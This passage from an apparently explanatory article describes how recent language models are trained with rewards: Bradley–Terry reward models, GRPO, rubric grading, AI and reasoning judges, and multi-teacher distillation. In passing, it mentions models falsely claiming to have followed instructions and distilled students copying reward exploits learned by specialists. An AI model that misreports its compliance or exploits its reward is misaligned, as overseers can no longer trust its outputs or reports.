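| Llama 2 | Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | Paid annotators | 14 stages of collection | Five rounds of RLHF |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, which contains the Bradley–Terry formula | A language model | One main stage | Between imitation and checkable problems |
| Kimi K2 | Ranking by pairwise judgments | Kimi K2, using rubrics | Critic updated throughout | Alongside checkable problems |
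| DeepSeek-V4 | Grades against rubrics | The policy itself | Judge and policy trained together | Training of specialist models |

Less is public about the most widely used assistants. According to Lambert, ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but the developers of the most complex models have not released full details, and the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. The published recipes therefore show what is possible at large scale but may not be typical.

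### Rewards from a program

A program can compare a final answer with a known solution, or run code against tests. The reward is then usually 1 or 0. Nobody has to compare two answers, so this reward does not use the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

DeepSeek trains on such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts each problem several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

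GRPO also works with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores for answers to different prompts may not be comparable. Subtracting the group's average cancels any constant shared by the scores of all answers to a prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the overall size of the gaps between scores. Two answers with scores of 2 and 1 get the same values, 1 and −1, as two answers with scores of 20 and 10.

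Code can check only part of what many requests require. For instructions with several constraints, Moonshot used code to check constraints such as length and a language model to check those that need interpretation. It added another check to catch false claims that the instructions had been followed.

### Rubrics

A rubric turns a vague standard into separate questions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this method to train agents that research a question and write a report. A language model grades the report on each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program divides the grade by 4 and takes a weighted average. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report earns grades of 4, 2 and 0. Its rubric reward is

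(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.67.

This makes up half of the total reward. Citation quality and format each count for a fifth, and search tool use for a tenth. If the report earns 0.5 for citations and 1 each for format and search tool use, the total is 0.73.

This calculation doesn't use a Bradley–Terry likelihood either, since the judge grades each report separately. A rubric also scores on an absolute scale, so four useless reports can all get 0, which gives GRPO no learning signal. A judge that ranks answers in pairs, like Kimi K2's critic, may still rank one of the four above the others.

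Rubric weights are a weakness because making one criterion count three times as much as another can be as arbitrary as the reward of −60 that Cheng and colleagues rejected. But the weights are easy to inspect, and a developer can change them, whereas the trade-offs in a reward model are hidden in millions or billions of parameters.

Grading many answers on many criteria takes a lot of computing. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two low-compute judges in training runs that are otherwise identical and use no KL penalty. One is an 8-billion-parameter model that generates a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The other is a linear classifier that uses the internal state of a frozen language model to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. If an answer has a 95% chance of meeting one criterion and a 55% chance of meeting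 another of equal weight, the classifier gives it a score of 0.75. A judge that marks a criterion as met whenever the chance exceeds one half gives it 1, the same score as an answer that certainly meets both.

### Comparisons made by AI

A language model can replace the human annotator without changing the loss. Developers can fit the usual Bradley–Terry reward model to the language model's preferences or train on them directly with DPO, as in Tülu 3.

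An AI judge can also report a probability, which a person who clicks on one of two answers doesn't do. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better, the loss is

−0.9 ln σ(g) − 0.1 ln σ(−g),

where g is A's score minus B's. It is lowest at g = ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas a bare verdict for A would favor an ever larger gap. Anthropic trained on such probabilities in *Constitutional AI*. But the percentages are the judge's own, and they may not match how often people would choose A.

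Developers can make some comparisons without a judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem once with this constraint and once without it, then labels the first poem as better. The Bradley–Terry formula was a model of how people choose, but here it serves only as a convenient loss function, because nobody chose between the poems.

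### Judges that reason before choosing

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it gives a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on preference data as the mainstream way to train one. During training, the model compares two answers and receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't.

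Rewarding a judge for matching a person's choice leads to a different result from maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. A judge that names A 70% of the time would match a randomly chosen person 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. One that always names A would match 70% of the time. Training therefore favors a judge that always sides with the majority, and its choices don't show how large that majority is.

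The difference can change which answer wins. In the earlier example with five annotators, the Bradley–Terry model ranked B first, while the majority votes on each pair ranked A first. A perfectly trained judge would match those majority votes, so developers who switch to reasoning judges may be replacing the Borda rule with the Copeland rule.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba worry more about lucky guesses. It is hard to reach the right answer to a math problem by bad reasoning, but a judge with two options will often pick the right one for a bad reason. In one of their examples, a judge correctly picks the first of two accounts of the French Revolution because it is better structured. It also rates both as factually correct, although the human annotator had marked down the second for historical errors. By their measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as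 did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

These percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the critiques, including its own, by how closely each matched the one a person had written. A sound objection that the annotator didn't mention could count as a flaw. The researchers tested several versions of this check on 49 hand-labeled cases, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the most accurate version was right in 46. Simply asking Gemini whether a critique was correct gave the right answer in only 36.

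Their remedy is a bonus for critiques that match the human one. The judge still gets 0 for a wrong verdict, but a right one earns up to twice as much if the critique matches. On two models, this consistently outperformed rewarding the verdict alone, with a steady advantage after about 70 training steps. Since written critiques are expensive, they also trained a second model to predict the combined reward for cases without a human critique. This model outputs a single number, which brings back the scalar reward model in a new role, but it is trained with squared error on numerical targets instead of a Bradley–Terry likelihood.

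### Reward models against their rivals

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a paper from Meta, still treats the Bradley–Terry loss as the standard way to train a reward model. Nikulkov trained several kinds of reward model on 90% of a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on the remaining 10%.

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry reward model | DPO-style reward |
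|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.5% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.6% | 84.4% |

With about 8,000 test pairs, the sampling error is well under half a point, so the gaps on this dataset are real, and they grow with model size. The test shows that a separate scoring network predicts preferences better than a policy's probabilities do. It can't show whether the Bradley–Terry assumption is right, because both methods fit the same logistic formula to the difference between two scores. It also doesn't measure how good a policy each reward would produce. All the Bradley–Terry accuracies are far above the 72% that InstructGPT's reward model reached, perhaps partly because the pairs in this dataset are easier to tell apart.

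When the models saw only the first half of each answer, the DPO-style reward models were right between 74% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 60% for the ordinary ones. Nikulkov's method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and adds two penalties that train the score at every word to predict the final score. This raised accuracy on half answers to 89% for the largest model and left accuracy on complete answers about the same. The model can then also serve as PPO's value network, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%.

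The evidence that reasoning judges work better than scalar reward models is weaker than their adoption suggests. DeepSeek credits its judge with robust scoring and better performance, but its description of the method gives no figures for the same policy trained with a scalar reward model.

In 2024, Hao Sun and colleagues proposed a simpler replacement for the Bradley–Terry model. They argued that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this. The classifier is trained on one answer at a time, labeled 1 if the answer won its comparison and 0 if it lost. It estimates how often the answer wins, and the log-odds of that estimate become the reward.

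Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each faces the other two equally often. Their win rates are 81%, 50% and 19%, which correspond to log-odds of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The log-odds keep the answers in the right order but widen the gaps from 1 to 1.42. Using these log-odds as rewards with the same KL penalty would therefore shift the policy further toward the best answer, but a developer can correct for this by raising the penalty.

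The classifier's weakness is that its scores depend on which answers are paired. If good answers are compared only with good ones and poor answers only with poor ones, both win half the time and the classifier can't distinguish them. A Bradley–Terry model can, provided that some comparisons link the two groups. Zermelo devised the formula to solve the same problem in uneven tournaments. The problem matters in RLHF because developers who keep collecting comparisons from their latest policy, as Anthropic did in 2022, mostly pair good answers with other good ones.

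### What remains of the KL penalty

Kimi K2 has no fixed Bradley–Terry reward model, but its training still uses the relation between rewards and probabilities behind the KL penalty. For each prompt, the algorithm samples several answers from the previous policy π_old and minimizes the average of

[r − r̄ − τ ln(π/π_old)]²,

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and τ controls how far the policy moves. The expression is zero when π = π_old e^((r − r̄)/τ). The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, except that a normalizing constant takes the place of r̄.

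Suppose the previous policy gives four answers equal probability, one answer has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and τ is 1. Kimi K2's approximate target multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by 2.12 and the others' by 0.78, while the exact formula gives 1.90 and 0.70. The ratio between the two factors is e in both cases, so the approximation gets the relative probabilities right. The larger change from InstructGPT is in the reference policy. InstructGPT used a fixed model, so its penalty limited how far training could move in total, whereas Kimi K2 uses the previous policy, so the term limits only each step.

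For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into a single student. The student writes its own answers and learns to minimize the weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. Lambert's textbook calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation and traces the modern version to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot used nine specialists for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026).

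Suppose two equally weighted specialists each give either a chatty or a formal answer, and one is chatty 90% of the time and the other 50%. The best student is chatty 75% of the time. Its probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, so they lean toward the more certain specialist.

When a single specialist has reached the optimum under its KL penalty, training a student to imitate it is equivalent to RLHF, because the student maximizes the specialist's penalized reward without computing a reward. In practice, the specialist falls short of the optimum, and the student also copies any exploits the specialist has learned.

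### Choosing problems and buying comparisons

Kimi K2's developers select training problems much as one would select informative pairs for comparison. They measure how often the model solves each math, science or logic problem after imitation training, and keep only those of moderate difficulty. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), which is also the information in a Bradley–Terry comparison. Eight attempts all have the same result less than 1% of the time when p = 0.5, but 66% of the time when p = 0.95. When the results are all the same, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward learns nothing from them. The rule applies to problems that a program can check, so it saves computation rather than annotators' time.

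Developers who buy human comparisons have to plan around contracts. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers use the first weeks for calibration and discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. They aim for the comparisons to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors schedule their workers far ahead, so a team that wants comparisons on math or coding has to book weeks in advance and can't easily wait for a better model to generate the answers being compared. Lambert estimates that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

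This schedule rules out an algorithm that picks each pair after seeing the previous verdict, as dueling bandit methods do, but a reward model trained on this week's pairs could still be used to choose next week's. Lambert's main advice on selecting pairs is to compare answers from the current family of models, because other models' answers have different patterns.

Besides comparing outputs, paid annotators now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, according to Lambert. At Moonshot, they also write some of the rubrics Kimi K2 uses to evaluate its own outputs.
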